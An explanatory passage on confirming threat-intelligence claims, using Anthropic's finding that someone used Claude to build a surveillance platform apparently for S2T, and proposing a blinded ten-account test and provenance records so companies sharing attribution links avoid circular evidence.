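An investigation can also confirm only part of a claim. Anthropic found someone using Claude to build a surveillance platform, apparently for a company called S2T. The platform's capabilities closely matched those in a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The account activity and the brochure are separate evidence about what the company was building. But the brochure also described later stages, such as breaking into people's devices, which Anthropic acknowledged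 it could not confirm. Anyone who cites both sources for those stages has only the brochure as evidence.

Two companies could test a suspected link without the first revealing which answer it expects. The first company could send ten sets of account details, one from the suspected actor and nine from unrelated accounts of the same kind, and ask which set best matches an operation on the second company's platform. A random guess would be right one time in ten, so picking the suspected actor's set would be better evidence than agreeing with a conclusion the second company had already read. Privacy rules might require the companies to use an intermediary or remove some details.

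Each company should also record which evidence it found itself and which it took from others. If a company later discovered that a link it had shared was wrong, the others could find and correct the conclusions that depended on it.
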